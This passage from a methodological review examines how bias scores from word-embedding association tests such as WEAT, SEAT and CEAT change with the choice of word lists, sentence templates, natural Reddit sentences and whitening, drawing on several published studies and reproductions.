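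Eight of the 12 lost results came from the three tests on European American and African American names, but two of those tests, the ones on résumé names, may be duplicates. They should use different pleasant and unpleasant words, but their effect sizes are identical to two decimals on both static models, before and after whitening, which suggests that both used the same words.

Whether the whitened scores are more accurate depends on the model. Ono and colleagues compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. On one standard set of word pairs, whitening raised the correlation from 0.263 to 0.620 for GPT-2 and from 0.560 to 0.658 for BERT. This is good evidence that the original cosines in those models were a poor basis for any association test. For word2vec, the correlation fell slightly on the same set, from 0.686 to 0.661, and rose slightly on another, so the original cosines needed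 little correction. Yet whitening reduced the mathematics and arts effect on word2vec from 0.97 to 0.09. Whitening stretches the directions with little variation, which can amplify noise as well as meaning, and the study does not establish which of the two scores is right.

Whitening also requires the analyst to choose a reference sample for estimating Σ and a small constant to keep the calculation stable. Ono and colleagues tried only one setting of each. They recommend publishing the whitened scores next to the original ones.

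## Experiments that change the word lists

The "door" and "curtain" example shows that a score can reverse when someone picks the words to reverse it. To find out how often ordinary lists disagree, researchers have to compare lists that people already use. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 of them from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced where the words came from:

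| Source of the words | Papers |
|---|---|
| The text under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 |
| Dictionaries and other word collections | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Government population data | 2 |

Some papers drew on several sources, so the numbers add up to more than 18. Words taken from the text under study are at least common in it. Census lists describe the United States, even if the text comes from elsewhere. Researchers who copy a list from earlier work may apply it to a kind of text on which nobody has tested it. Antoniak and Mimno never found the full list for one paper, and for several others they couldn't tell which list went with which experiment.

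They then trained word2vec on four collections of a size that social scientists might study: New York Times articles from spring 2016 (7 million words), Wikipedia articles (99 million), and two sets of reviews from the book site Goodreads, one for romance (25 million) and one for history and biography (14 million). For each collection they trained 20 models, each on its own bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample has as many documents as the original collection, drawn at random with replacement, so some documents appear several times and others not at all. If a result varies a lot across the 20 models, it depends heavily on which documents are in the collection.

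### Six lists of female words

Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers write about women more negatively in one genre than in another. They took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to the average vector of the unpleasant words from the 2017 WEAT paper. All six lists gave similar results on the romance reviews, but the results varied widely on the history and biography reviews. The two genres hardly differ with some lists and differ a lot with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. Results also varied between lists on the ready-made Google News vectors, which come from a far larger collection.

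The measure here is a plain cosine, without the similarities for male words or pleasant words that a full WEAT would subtract, so the result doesn't show how much the effect size d would vary.

The six lists also differ in content, even though they share a label. The list from Caliskan and colleagues has eight words, such as "sister", "daughter" and "she", and six of them also appear in a list from a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The Caliskan list shares no words with a list of 22 that includes "noblewoman", "nun", "coquette" and "witch". The sixth list contains stereotyped occupations, such as "nanny", "hairdresser" and "secretary", and hardly any words that mean a woman. Treating these lists as interchangeable probably causes some of the scatter.

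### Coherence and the surname lists

To compare many pairs of lists at once, Antoniak and Mimno used a measure they call coherence. They subtract the average vector of one list from that of the other and rank every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with the resulting vector. Coherence is the difference between the two lists' mean ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is near 1 when the lists are at opposite ends of the ranking and near 0 when their words are mixed together. The calculation doesn't use attribute words, so coherence describes only the target lists.

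These are the highest and lowest values for published lists on the Wikipedia models:

| Pair of lists | Examples | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Career, family | executive, salary; home, parents | 0.933 |
| Asian, Caucasian | asian, china; caucasian, america | 0.910 |
| Female, male (2017 WEAT paper) | sister, she; brother, he | 0.909 |
| Female, male (a longer list from 2018) | countrywoman, sororal; countryman, fraternal | 0.375 |
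| Asian, Chinese surnames | cho, wong; chung, liu | 0.110 |
| Black, White surnames | harris, howard; harris, nelson | 0.050 |

The lowest value occurs because the two surname lists, with 20 names each, share 19 of them. Only "howard" and "nelson" differ. The shared names cancel in the subtraction, so the direction runs from "nelson" to "howard". They also cancel when the mean ranks are compared, so the gap between the lists is a twentieth of the gap between those two names. It can't exceed 0.050, even if the two names are at opposite ends of the vocabulary. A WEAT with these targets would compare only two surnames, because S would equal s(howard) − s(nelson).

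The names come from US census data, and the 2018 paper that compiled them already noted that common surnames don't distinguish the two groups. Readers can see the problem by comparing the lists, without training a model. The Asian and Chinese lists have a similar flaw, since 15 of the 17 Chinese surnames are also on the Asian list.

The two pairs of female and male lists are more informative because both are meant to capture the same concept in the same text, yet one scores 0.909 and the other 0.375. The lower-scoring pair includes "sororal", "airwomen" and "dowry" in the female list and "andropause", "brideprice" and "governors" in the male list. Several of these words are rare, and "governors" has little to do with being male.

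High coherence doesn't show that a list is good. The Asian list consists of "asian" three times, "asia" twice and "china" once, and the Caucasian list includes "america" twice and "europe". Together they score 0.910, but they separate continents at least as clearly as groups of people. The measure is also somewhat circular, because the ranking scores the same words that define the direction. For comparison, Antoniak and Mimno generated random lists, each with one word and its four nearest neighbours. Two lists of foods that both contain "onions" still scored 0.552.

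### WEAT, principal components and the reproduction

For WEAT, Antoniak and Mimno used their pairs of lists as targets and kept the attributes fixed, with "good" as list A and "bad" as list B. They calculated the test statistic S and its significance for each pair but give no table of the results. They report only that WEAT follows the same trend as their other main method, which works less well when the two lists in a pair are similar.

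That method comes from the 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. It pairs the words ("woman" with "man", "she" with "he") and, as RIPA does with several pairs, finds the first principal component of the differences. For generated lists of Wikipedia nouns, the similarity between two lists correlated at −0.67 with the proportion of variation that this component explained. For WEAT, such a trend follows almost directly from the formula, because S must be close to zero if X and Y have nearly the same average vector when every word is scaled to length 1.

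The experiment's fixed attributes, "good" and "bad", are a weakness because antonyms appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors, which makes the direction between them fragile. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022), which places descriptions of people on scales between opposite adjectives, uses a set of adjectives at each end partly because single words are unstable. WEAT results for "good" and "bad" may therefore vary more than results for lists of eight or 25 attribute words.

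The principal-component method also depends on how the words are paired. With the original gender pairs, one component dominated on the New York Times models, and it separated male from female words fairly well. After Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, no component dominated, and "mother" and "aunt" were at the same end as "father" and "son". With social-class words such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled pairs explained more of the variation than the original ones. Pairing doesn't affect WEAT, which averages over each list.

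van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original code wasn't public, so they rebuilt everything from the paper and from emails with Antoniak. Most of the findings held up:

| Original finding | Reproduction |
|---|---|
| Lists of female words disagree about unpleasantness | Confirmed |
| Shuffled gender pairs no longer separate male from female | Confirmed |
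| Similar lists have lower coherence | Confirmed on all four collections |
| Similar lists explain less variation | Confirmed on Wikipedia and the New York Times, but absent or slightly reversed on Goodreads |
| Vocabulary sizes | Not reproduced (228,318 words for Wikipedia, against 546,828) |

The reproduction matches the original more in its general pattern than in its numbers. On the New York Times models, the least coherent generated pairs scored about 0.06 in the reproduction and between 0.55 and 0.71 in the original, although the two studies used different random lists. Van der Togt and colleagues also combined results for a word by averaging its vectors over the 20 models, which is doubtful because separately trained models don't normally share the same axes. Their use of a single random seed may have kept the axes roughly aligned. Both studies show that lists matter, but neither reports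 how much d changes from one list to another.

### Ten gendered word pairs

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) give more exact figures for the association score s, which is calculated one step before d, in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. They scored 320 professions on the Google News vectors with ten gendered pairs, one pair at a time, so each attribute list held a single word, such as "she" in one and "he" in the other.

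Changing the pair often switched a profession's direction between male and female. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same direction with all ten pairs. The paper summarizes this agreement with kappa, which is 1 when all the pairs agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.45 for the direction of s.

The size of the score changed too. Zhang and colleagues counted a change as relevant if it was at least one standard deviation of the scores of some 48,000 common words. On average, 69% of switches between pairs passed that threshold. This figure exaggerates the instability because the threshold is easy to reach. If scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation, 48% of differences would pass it. The higher figure of 69%, together with moderate agreement on direction, suggests that scores vary more among professions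 than among common words, which makes the threshold even easier to reach.

The choice of word pair mattered more than the choice between s and RIPA. With the pair held fixed, the two formulas agreed closely on direction (mean kappa 0.83), but RIPA's agreement across the ten pairs was only 0.42. When Zhang and colleagues replaced "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen", 91 of the 320 professions (28%) changed direction on RIPA. Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected the effect of this swap to be negligible.

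The angles between the difference vectors ("she" minus "he", and so on) explain much of this. The ten vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.5, far above the average of zero for random words. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two vectors that far apart would give opposite signs to a third of all words if words were scattered evenly in all directions. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the link by showing that pairs with more similar difference vectors agreed more often about the professions.

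They also changed the form of the words. The third and fourth columns of the next table compare each pair's results with the known answers for 58 traits that a 1970s inventory classifies as masculine or feminine (such as "assertive" and "compassionate") and 26 animal names with a grammatical or dictionary gender (such as "rooster" and "lioness").

| Pair | Agreement with the same pair capitalised | Agreement with stereotyped traits | Agreement with animal names |
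|---|---|---|---|
| she, he | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| her, his | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| woman, man | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| mary, john | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| herself, himself | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| daughter, son | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| mother, father | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| gal, guy | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| girl, boy | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| female, male | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

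Capitalising "gal" and "guy" removed almost all agreement, probably because "Gal" and "Guy" are also first names. Changing the form of the profession also reduced agreement. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" scored as male and "surgeons" as female. Over 230 professions, the mean agreement with the ordinary singular was 0.58 for capitalised forms, 0.46 for plurals and 0.29 for words in full capitals. Few analysts would choose full capitals, which are rare outside headlines and abbreviations, but they could easily use plurals without thinking about the choice.

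### Longer lists

A standard WEAT uses eight or more words per list, and averaging over them should make its scores steadier than those from a single pair. If all the difference vectors had the same length and any two had a cosine of 0.5, the average of eight pairs would have a cosine of 0.89 with the average of eight other pairs, an angle of 27 degrees. For evenly scattered words, the proportion whose scores change sign when one set of pairs replaces the other would be about 15%, compared with a third for single pairs. Since d also averages over the target words, it should change sign less often than the score of a single profession.

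Very long target lists can give effects in the same direction across models. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, measured the gender association of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, from static embeddings to recent generative models, and compared it with people's ratings of how concrete each term is. More abstract terms tended to have stronger male associations in all 12 models, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.23.

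The choice of terms still affected the size of the result. The average correlation was −0.25 for phrases but only −0.09 for single words, and one model showed a small reversal for single words. The single-word average stayed negative after Guilbeault and Desikan removed nouns for people, gendered words and function words. These comparisons vary the target words, so they don't directly show the effect of changing the gendered words.

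Adding words helps only if they share the intended difference. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, give examples from BERT and ELMo, an earlier contextual model. These models give each occurrence of a word its own vector, so two words are enough to calculate principal components. For "man" and "woman", the first component separated the two cleanly. When "boy" and "girl" were added, it separated adults from children instead. When "Mary" and "John" were added to "man" and "woman", it mostly separated names from ordinary nouns.

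"Male" and "female" were a poor pair. On ELMo, the main directions for those two words did not separate "man" from "woman". Sedoc and Ungar point out that people seldom use the words as nouns for a person and more often apply them to animals ("the male parrot") or exceptions ("the male model"). Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem on word2vec, where this pair placed only 14 of the 26 animal names on the correct side, compared with 20 for "she" and "he".

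Sedoc and Ungar were studying methods for removing bias, and their evidence is mostly plots. The age problem only partly affects WEAT. If list A contains "man" and "boy" and list B contains "woman" and "girl", each average includes one adult and one child, so age largely cancels in the subtraction. If B contained "woman" and "mother" instead, the difference would mix gender with age and parenthood.

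### Lists in 24 languages

Translation changes every word on a list. In *Global Voices, Local Biases*, Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023) adapted six of the ten WEAT tests to 24 languages. They left out the tests on European American and African American names, which make little sense in most countries outside the United States, and the test on young and old people's names. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's output, supplied gendered forms and alternative translations where necessary, and added five words per category. For example, they added "chamomile" and "rose hip" to the Danish list of flowers.

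Mukherjee and colleagues compared the raw machine translations with the corrected ones, without the added words, to isolate the effect of translation quality. The corrected lists more often gave larger effects, and in Korean they did so for all six tests. The paper treats larger effects as a sign of better measurement. That is reasonable for flowers and insects, where nearly everyone expects a strong effect and mistranslated words would weaken it. For mathematics and gender, nobody knows in advance how large the effect should be in a given language, so a larger measured effect could be less accurate.

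In German, a gender result that was significant with Google's translations was not significant with the full human lists. Because those lists had corrected translations, gendered forms and added words, the comparison can't show which of these changes mattered. German nouns for people often have separate masculine and feminine forms, so even a perfect translator has to decide whether to include one form or both.

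Similar scores in two languages don't prove that the lists are equivalent. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) used male and female target words with stereotyped adjectives and verbs in short sentences. With IndicSBERT, a model for Indian languages, d was 0.93 in Hindi and 0.94 in English. Two quite different sets of associations can produce the same d because it discards the scale of the scores.

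### Why lists for one concept disagree

Ambiguous words are one reason word choice changes test scores. "White" is a colour as well as a group of people, "lion" can mean a male or any member of the species, and "guy" can be a name or a word for a man. In a static model, an ambiguous word's vector depends on which of its meanings is common in the training text, which could explain why a list works on newspaper articles but not on book reviews.

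Rare words have noisier vectors because they appear in few contexts in the training text. Antoniak and Mimno followed the common practice of dropping any word that occurred fewer than ten times and running the test with the rest. The same list can therefore have different members in two collections without the analyst noticing. Names are especially likely to be missing, and in the reproduction some pairs of name lists dropped out entirely because some of their names had no vectors.

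Other lists contain the stereotype they are supposed to detect. A published list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so it will appear close to female words even in text that never links women with housework. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which could raise the score of any group that the text describes as overweight or old. The unpleasant words in the original WEAT include "poverty", "jail" and "cancer", so a group could score as unpleasant because reporters often mention it in stories about poverty, even if they don't dislike it. Whether that counts as bias depends on the question.

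Lists may also differ in something other than the intended concept, even when each word looks harmless. In one published pair of lists for racial roles, the Black side has "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless", and the White side has "manager", "executive", "redneck", "hillbilly", "leader" and "farmer". These lists differ in social status, tone and the kinds of activity they describe, so a score based on them can't show which difference produced it.

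### When lists measure different concepts

Word lists can produce different scores because their words differ in meaning. "Mother" and "father" refer to parents, "gal" and "guy" belong to casual speech, and "she" and "he" can refer to almost anyone. If a text presents mothers as gentle but doesn't present women in general that way, the scores might differ for that reason rather than through error. Zhang and colleagues mention such differences in connotation as one likely reason for their results, although they also conclude that much of the measured bias is an artefact of the measures.

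Their table partly supports both views. "Mother" and "father" came closest to the stereotyped traits (0.45), while "woman" and "man" were near chance (0.07). On the animal names, "woman" and "man" did better (0.54) than "mother" and "father" (0.23). If each pair is better at a different task, they may be measuring different things. But the difference on animals is four names out of 26, and with ten pairs in the table, one was likely to do well on the traits by luck. "Female" and "male" did poorly on both tasks, so they look more like a bad pair than a measure of a different concept.

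Tests with known answers can identify some faulty lists. A list meant to capture gender should put "lioness" and "rooster" on opposite sides, and if it can't, subtle differences in meaning aren't a convincing explanation. Words on the same list should also mostly give similar results. Repeating the comparison on new samples of text would help separate noise from lasting differences, since random differences should change from sample to sample. A lasting difference could still come from an ambiguous word, which would be ambiguous in every sample.

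Explanations found after seeing a score are weaker evidence. In Thai, the flowers and insects test gave an effect size (d) of 1.06 with a multilingual model and −0.63 with a Thai one. Mukherjee and colleagues preferred the Thai model's result, that insects are more pleasant than flowers, because a web search suggested that many Thais consider certain insects a delicacy. Their Thai annotator considered eating insects common but didn't connect it with liking or disliking them.

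The Tagalog case is more troubling because the paper describes a significant link between mathematics and female words that its own data don't support. The appendix lists ten scores for this test, from −0.65 to 0.84. None of the negative scores is significant, and the only significant score links mathematics with male words. Yet the Tagalog annotator partly agreed that the reported link matched local attitudes. An annotator's agreement can't count for much if annotators may also agree with results that the data don't support.

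Better evidence would come from stating what each list should measure, and how it should differ from the others, before calculating any scores. People who don't know the results could then rate the same words or texts for each concept. If the scores from two lists each followed their own set of ratings, the lists would be measuring different concepts. If one list's scores followed neither set, that list would probably be bad. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026), a study of Chinese posts about fitness, includes checks of this kind for word lists on several aspects of exercise motivation. It examines whether the words on each list form the expected structure, compares the scores with human annotations and a simpler dictionary method, and tests whether the direction defined by each pair of lists stays stable over time.

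## Experiments that change the sentences around the words

Because a contextual model's vector for a word depends on the sentence, the analyst has to choose sentences as well as words. The simplest option is to enter the word alone, but the model then treats it as a one-word sentence, which is unlike most of the text it was trained on. Researchers have mainly tried instead either artificial sentences that mean as little as possible or sentences that people wrote for some other purpose.

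### SEAT and its neutral templates

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) built SEAT's artificial sentences from templates they describe as "semantically bleached", such as "[word] is here" and "[word] are things". Names become sentences such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there", and unpleasant words become sentences such as "They are evil" and "That can kill". Apart from the inserted word, the sentences contain little but pointing words such as "this" and "there", so any difference between their vectors should come from the inserted word.

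The model turns each sentence into one vector, which the WEAT formula uses in place of a word vector. Eight names in six templates would make a target list of 48 sentences.

May and colleagues tested seven publicly available models. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. Three others (InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder) are designed to produce one vector for a whole sentence. ELMo, GPT and BERT produce one for each word, so the researchers had to choose how to get a single vector. They used the average of the word vectors for ELMo, the last word's vector for GPT, and the vector of a special marker at the start of every input for BERT.

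Most tests used single words and neutral templates. Two tests also used sentences with relevant content. These two come from a psychology experiment on the double bind women face in jobs seen as male. People rated successful women as less likable than successful men, and rated women as less competent when their success was unclear. The competence test compares "[name] is an engineer" with "The engineer is [adjective]". A positive score means men's names are closer to the favourable adjectives.

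| Test | Input | Averaged GloVe | InferSent | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Word alone | 1.50* | 1.56* | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | Neutral templates | 1.56* | 1.65* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European American, African American names | Word alone | 1.41* | 1.33* | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| | Neutral templates | 0.52* | 1.07* | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Double bind: competent | Word alone | 1.62 | 1.09 | −0.28 | −0.81 |
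| | Neutral templates | 0.79* | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| | Engineer sentences | 0.84 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Double bind: likable | Word alone | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.91 | −0.55 |
| | Neutral templates | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| | Engineer sentences | 0.51 | 1.33 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

An asterisk marks scores that were still significant at 0.01 after a correction for the large number of tests.

BERT's competence score was −0.81 for words alone, 0.39 in neutral templates and 1.17 in the engineer sentences. The names and adjectives were the same, so the sentences account for the change, although none of the three scores was significant after the correction. May and colleagues' main results include 42 pairs of scores, each comparing words alone with the same words in neutral templates. Six pairs changed sign, all on ELMo, GPT or BERT, and none of those pairs had two significant scores. Scores from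 the models designed for whole sentences changed in size but kept the same sign.

Averaged GloVe is a useful comparison because its word vectors don't change with context. The vector for "This is Katie" is the average of three fixed vectors. Yet putting the names in templates reduced their score from 1.41 to 0.52. Every average includes the template words, so sentences from different templates differ for reasons unrelated to the names. This probably increases the spread within each list, which lowers d. The templates hardly changed the flowers and insects score, so they don't affect all lists equally.

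### Similar tests with different results

May and colleagues also looked for tests that should agree. The mathematics and science tests both compare a technical subject with the arts, and their lists are equally long, so their p-values should be close. On averaged GloVe with templates, both were 0.00001, the smallest value the program could report. On BERT they were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, and on GPT they were 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. A moderate change in d can change a p-value a lot, but a gap as wide as GPT's is hard to explain that way.

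ELMo's results looked even stranger, because its p-values on the three tests of European American and African American names fell from 1 to 0.0001 as the word lists got shorter, when longer lists should make an effect easier to detect. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) later found that the code behind the ELMo scores had mistakenly used the model's character vectors instead of its word vectors. Fixing the error changed the career and family score from −0.38 to 1.38 and the flowers and insects score from 0.42 to 1.18. ELMo's odd results are therefore not evidence against the templates, but those from BERT, GPT and GenSen still are.

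May and colleagues concluded that SEAT results may not extend beyond the particular words and sentences in the test. They suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for these models. Later work on anisotropy supports the second explanation. May and colleagues also warned that SEAT can detect a bias but can't show that a model has none, and they advised against ranking models by their number of significant scores.

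*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also calls SEAT erratic when templates include more context, but supports this only with a reference to an unexplained "Assignment 3". It treats non-significant scores on a debiased BERT as a sign that SEAT is ineffective, although successful debiasing would also produce non-significant scores.

### How far neutral templates agree with one another

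If neutral templates add no meaning, it shouldn't matter which one an analyst uses. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They drew 20 random sets of professions, each with ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male jobs, and calculated a gender score for every set with one template at a time. Then they correlated the scores from each pair of templates. A correlation of 1 would mean that both templates put the 20 sets in the same order, with proportional gaps between their scores.

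They did this once with the vector of BERT's opening marker, as in SEAT, and once with the vector of the inserted word. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) had proposed the second option because a sentence vector mixes the word with the rest of the sentence.

| Templates compared | Correlation, sentence vector | Correlation, word's own vector |
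|---|---|---|
| "This is the [word]", "That is the [word]" | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| "This is the [word]", "Here is the [word]" | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| "There is the [word]", "The [word] is there" | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| "There is the [word]", "The [word] is here" | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| "It is the [word]", "The [word] is a person" | −0.48 | 0.62 |
| Mean of all 28 pairs of SEAT templates | 0.28 | 0.67 |

With sentence vectors, even "this" and "that" gave only moderately similar results, and eight of the 28 correlations were negative. The word's own vector gave much steadier results, with no negative correlations. Word order still mattered, because templates that put the word last mostly agreed with one another but agreed less well with "The [word] is here".

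These correlations probably make the templates look worse than they are. All 20 sets come from the same pool of jobs, so they may differ so little that any noise reorders them. With 20 sets, a correlation also has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The experiment shows that changing the template changes how similar word lists rank, but it doesn't show how much d changes.

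Delobelle and colleagues also measured neutrality more directly, by comparing the words BERT predicts for the empty slot in "This is the [word]" with its predictions in other templates. They used relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. For gendered words, the other seven SEAT templates scored between 0.05 and 0.22. Two templates with obvious content scored higher, at 1.49 for one about an engineer and 0.72 for one about a nurse. The SEAT templates are fairly neutral about gender by this measure, but their bias scores still disagree, so checking a template's predictions isn't enough to show that it will give the same bias score as another.

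Using the word's own vector doesn't solve the problem for sentences with more content. On average, scores from the SEAT templates correlated at 0.34 with those from the engineer sentence and at 0.05 with those from the nurse sentence. Even the same result in all eight neutral templates would therefore be weak evidence about sentences that mention a job.

### CEAT: many natural sentences and one pooled score

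Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped templates altogether. Their test, CEAT, which appeared in its conference version in 2021, takes sentences from comments on the discussion site Reddit and works in four steps:

1. Collect many sentences that contain each target or attribute word, and compute the word's vector in each of them.
2. Pick one vector at random for every word.
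3. Calculate d from those vectors with the ordinary WEAT formula.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and pool the values of d.

The published code makes 10,000 draws by default. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) kept this setting when it applied three CEAT tests to compressed models.

For the pooling, Guo and Caliskan borrowed a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the statistical method that medical researchers use to combine trials. It treats each draw as a small study with its own true effect:

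pooled d = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size from draw i, and vᵢ is its weight:

vᵢ = 1 / (variance within draw i + variance between draws)

The variance within a draw measures how uncertain its value of d is, given its few words, while the variance between draws measures how much the effect differs from one set of sentences to another. Draws with less variance within them get more weight. But the variance between draws is the same for every draw, so when it is large, the weights are nearly equal and the pooled value is close to a plain average.

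Suppose three draws give effect sizes (d) of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The usual estimate of the variance between draws is 0.26. The weights are 1/0.36, 1/0.46 and 1/0.36, or 2.78, 2.17 and 2.78, and the pooled d is 0.39. Its standard error is one divided by the square root of the summed weights, or 0.36. CEAT divides the pooled d by its standard error and looks up the result on a normal curve, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.28.

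If the same three values each occurred a thousand times, the pooled d would still be 0.39, but its standard error would fall to about 0.01. The p-value would be practically zero, even though a third of the draws would still have the opposite sign.

### What pooling fixes and what it hides

Pooling across sentences prevents a single odd sentence from determining the result, so an analyst can't choose, deliberately or by accident, the one context in which a stereotype appears or disappears. It is also clearer what a pooled score measures than what a single-template score measures, because the pooled score is an average over a stated collection of sentences.

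The p-value is much less useful. With 10,000 draws, almost any average that isn't exactly zero becomes significant. When Husse and Spitz ran CEAT on five models, the only non-significant scores were for gender on BLOOM. A score of −0.02 for gender and occupations on GPT-2 was significant at 0.01. If the individual draws were spread evenly around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3, 47% of them would be positive, so the sign of the pooled score would be almost no help in predicting the result for the next set of sentences. Readers need the spread of the draws, or at least the proportion on each side of zero, as well as the average.

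More draws also can't make up for a short word list. Every draw uses the same words, so a badly chosen name affects all 10,000 values of d, and the small standard error reflects only the choice of sentences.

Natural sentences can also reduce d, because they vary a word's vector and so spread out the scores within each list. In the invented example from the start, the gap between the two lists was 0.08, the spread within them was 0.01 and d was 1.94. If random sentences added variation with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every score, the gap would on average stay the same, but a typical d for long lists would be only about 0.89. Pooling averages values of d that are already reduced, so extra draws don't correct the reduction. A CEAT score can therefore be lower than a score from templates even if the underlying association is equally strong.

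Averaging each word's vectors over many sentences before calculating d would remove much of this noise. But it would also hide any real difference between contexts, which CEAT is designed to include.

### Templates and Reddit comments on the same models

Husse and Spitz ran several methods on the same eight tests and five models: ELMo, BERT, GPT-2, and two large text generators from 2022, OPT and BLOOM. In the next table, the first two score columns for each model both use templates but take different vectors from them. The third uses the word's own vector in Reddit comments, pooled as in CEAT.

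| Test | BERT, sentence vector | BERT, word vector | BERT, Reddit | GPT-2, sentence vector | GPT-2, word vector | GPT-2, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| European American, African American | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Male, female; career, family | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mental, physical disease | −0.06 | 0.46 | 0.02 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.06 |
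| Terms for disability | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Male, female; occupations | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| White men, Black women; all stereotyped traits | −0.53 | 1.49 | 0.54 | −0.33 | −0.52 | 0.48 |
| White men, Black women; traits specific to the combination | −0.54 | 1.38 | 0.51 | −0.30 | −0.88 | 0.30 |

On BERT, scores on the tests of white men and Black women rose from about −0.5 to more than 1.3 when the researchers used the word's vector instead of the sentence's. On GPT-2, scores on the same tests changed sign when Reddit comments replaced the templates. Across all 40 combinations of model and test, changing the vector reversed the sign seven times, and changing from templates to Reddit comments reversed it five times, not counting one pooled score of 0.00. The comparison between templates and Reddit comments doesn't isolate the effect of the sentences,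 because CEAT, which uses the Reddit comments, also pools its results.

The Reddit scores on BERT are on average less than half the template scores (0.38 against 0.85 for the word's own vector). Extra variation within the lists would produce this pattern, though the templates may also exaggerate some associations.

Some results were stable. With the coding error fixed, every ELMo score was positive with all three methods, and the correlations between the methods were 0.79 or higher. The flowers and insects test was the only one to give a significant score on all five models with sentence vectors and templates. Husse and Spitz's results did not appear to depend on whether they represented a split word by its first piece, its last piece or the average of its pieces. Delobelle and colleagues similarly found a correlation of about 0.9 between scores from the first piece and from the average.

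### Two runs of the same published test

Published scores can differ because of details that a methods section may not mention. For SEAT on BERT, Husse and Spitz used a cleaned set of templates and possibly a different version of the model. They describe the difference from the original results as slight, but their career and family score was 1.05, while the earlier one was −0.34. Because the model version may also have changed, the comparison can't show how much the templates contributed.

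Their CEAT scores differ from Guo and Caliskan's by more than 0.3 in six of the 18 cases that both papers report. They write that the scores differ "only marginally" and attribute the variation to random sampling. That description is mostly fair for ELMo (1.32 against 1.35 for flowers and insects, for example), but on BERT the score for mental and physical disease fell from 0.40 to 0.02. Random selection of sentences should change a score pooled over 10,000 draws by far less than that. Differences in the model version, the word lists or the code seem more likely causes.

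Husse and Spitz identify a probable cause for the largest difference, a change on GPT-2 from −0.19 to 0.48 in one of the tests on white men and Black women. Guo and Caliskan had shortened compound terms to single words, such as "fried-chicken" to "chicken", while Husse and Spitz kept the full terms. If this explanation is right, the choice of terms changed the sign of a score that was already averaged over thousands of sentences.

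### Which sentences, and whose?

The usual defence of CEAT is that people rarely write sentences like "This is Katie", so a score from natural sentences better describes how a model behaves in use. This is a good objection to relying on templates, but natural sentences can come from many different sources. Husse and Spitz used comments posted in 2014 on a site whose audience they describe as mostly young, male and American. They suggest repeating the tests on news reports and European Parliament debates, where the same names and occupations would appear in very different contexts.

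With static embeddings, the score describes a model trained on a known body of text. CEAT adds another body of text during testing. If Reddit users mention one group's names mainly in arguments about crime, the surrounding words will move the embeddings of those names closer to those of unpleasant words, even in a model that has learned no link between the two. The score then combines the model's associations with those in the comments. Husse and Spitz acknowledge this ambiguity, saying that a negative score might reflect either the contexts or the bias itself.

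Rare words make the problem worse. Husse and Spitz could find few comments in their sample for the name Tanisha. A rare name would have only a handful of contexts, perhaps from a few conversations, compared with thousands for a common name. The names in racial bias tests differ in frequency, so the sample may represent one list better than the other.

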